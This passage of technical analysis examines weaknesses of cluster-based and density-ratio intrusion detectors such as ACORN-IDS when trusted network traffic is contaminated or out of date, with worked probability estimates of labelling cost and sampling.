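The method treats a whole cluster as normal if it contains a single trusted flow, so it can't separate an attack from ordinary traffic in the same cluster. Suppose the 200 transfers share a cluster with 1,800 legitimate uploads. The trusted set almost certainly contains at least one of those uploads, so the autoencoder learns to give the transfers codes similar to those of ordinary traffic. Using more clusters would help separate the two groups, but it would also leave more rare legitimate behaviour without a trusted flow.

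The rule is also fragile if the verification was imperfect. If 0.1% of the supposedly trusted flows are really the intruder's transfers, a trusted set of 1,000 flows has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly does. Even if the transfers form their own cluster, one such flow in the trusted set is enough to label the cluster normal. Verifying more flows at the same error rate makes this failure more likely.

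The density ratio tolerates such mistakes much better. If a share δ of the trusted set is contaminated with the same kind of anomaly, and r stands for p⁻(x)/p⁺(x), the ratio becomes

((1 − ε) + ε · r) / ((1 − δ) + δ · r)

This still rises with r as long as δ < ε. At ε = 2% and δ = 0.1%, a cell that contains only transfers has a ratio of 20, and an ordinary cell has one of about 0.98. A cluster rule that compared each cluster's share of the recording with its share of the trusted set would keep much of this robustness. The difference disappears only when the trusted set is as contaminated as the recording.

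Drift causes the opposite error. The 1,000 new uploads in the earlier batch could come from a backup service or an intruder. A single verified upload from the backup service can resolve this ambiguity, because it makes the whole cluster normal. But if the team collected its trusted set before the IT department installed the service, the cluster contains no trusted point. ACORN-IDS then labels the service an attack and trains the autoencoder to push it away from ordinary traffic. It also stores some of the uploads with that label and reuses them in later training, so the mistake can persist into later periods. Classifiers based on the density ratio fail in the same way, because the ratio is infinite wherever new normal behaviour has no counterpart in the trusted set.

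The published tests don't show how quickly the detectors deteriorate when the trusted data are out of date. Normal traffic didn't change in the CND-IDS experiments, and ACORN-IDS received a new trusted sample of current normal traffic in every period.

Keeping the trusted examples current could take a lot of work. Fuhrman and colleagues set aside 10% of the normal data as trusted, which is about 227,000 flows in CICIDS2017. The operator in the power-grid trial of OWAD labelled about 200 log entries in half an hour. At that speed, labelling 227,000 flows would take nearly 570 hours.

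Checking a few flows from each cluster that has no trusted point would be much faster, but one flow isn't enough if the cluster may contain both normal and attack flows. If 10% of a cluster's flows belong to an intruder, checking one at random misses the attack nine times out of ten. Checking ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the intruder's flows, and checking 30 raises that to 96%, provided the analyst recognises the attack.
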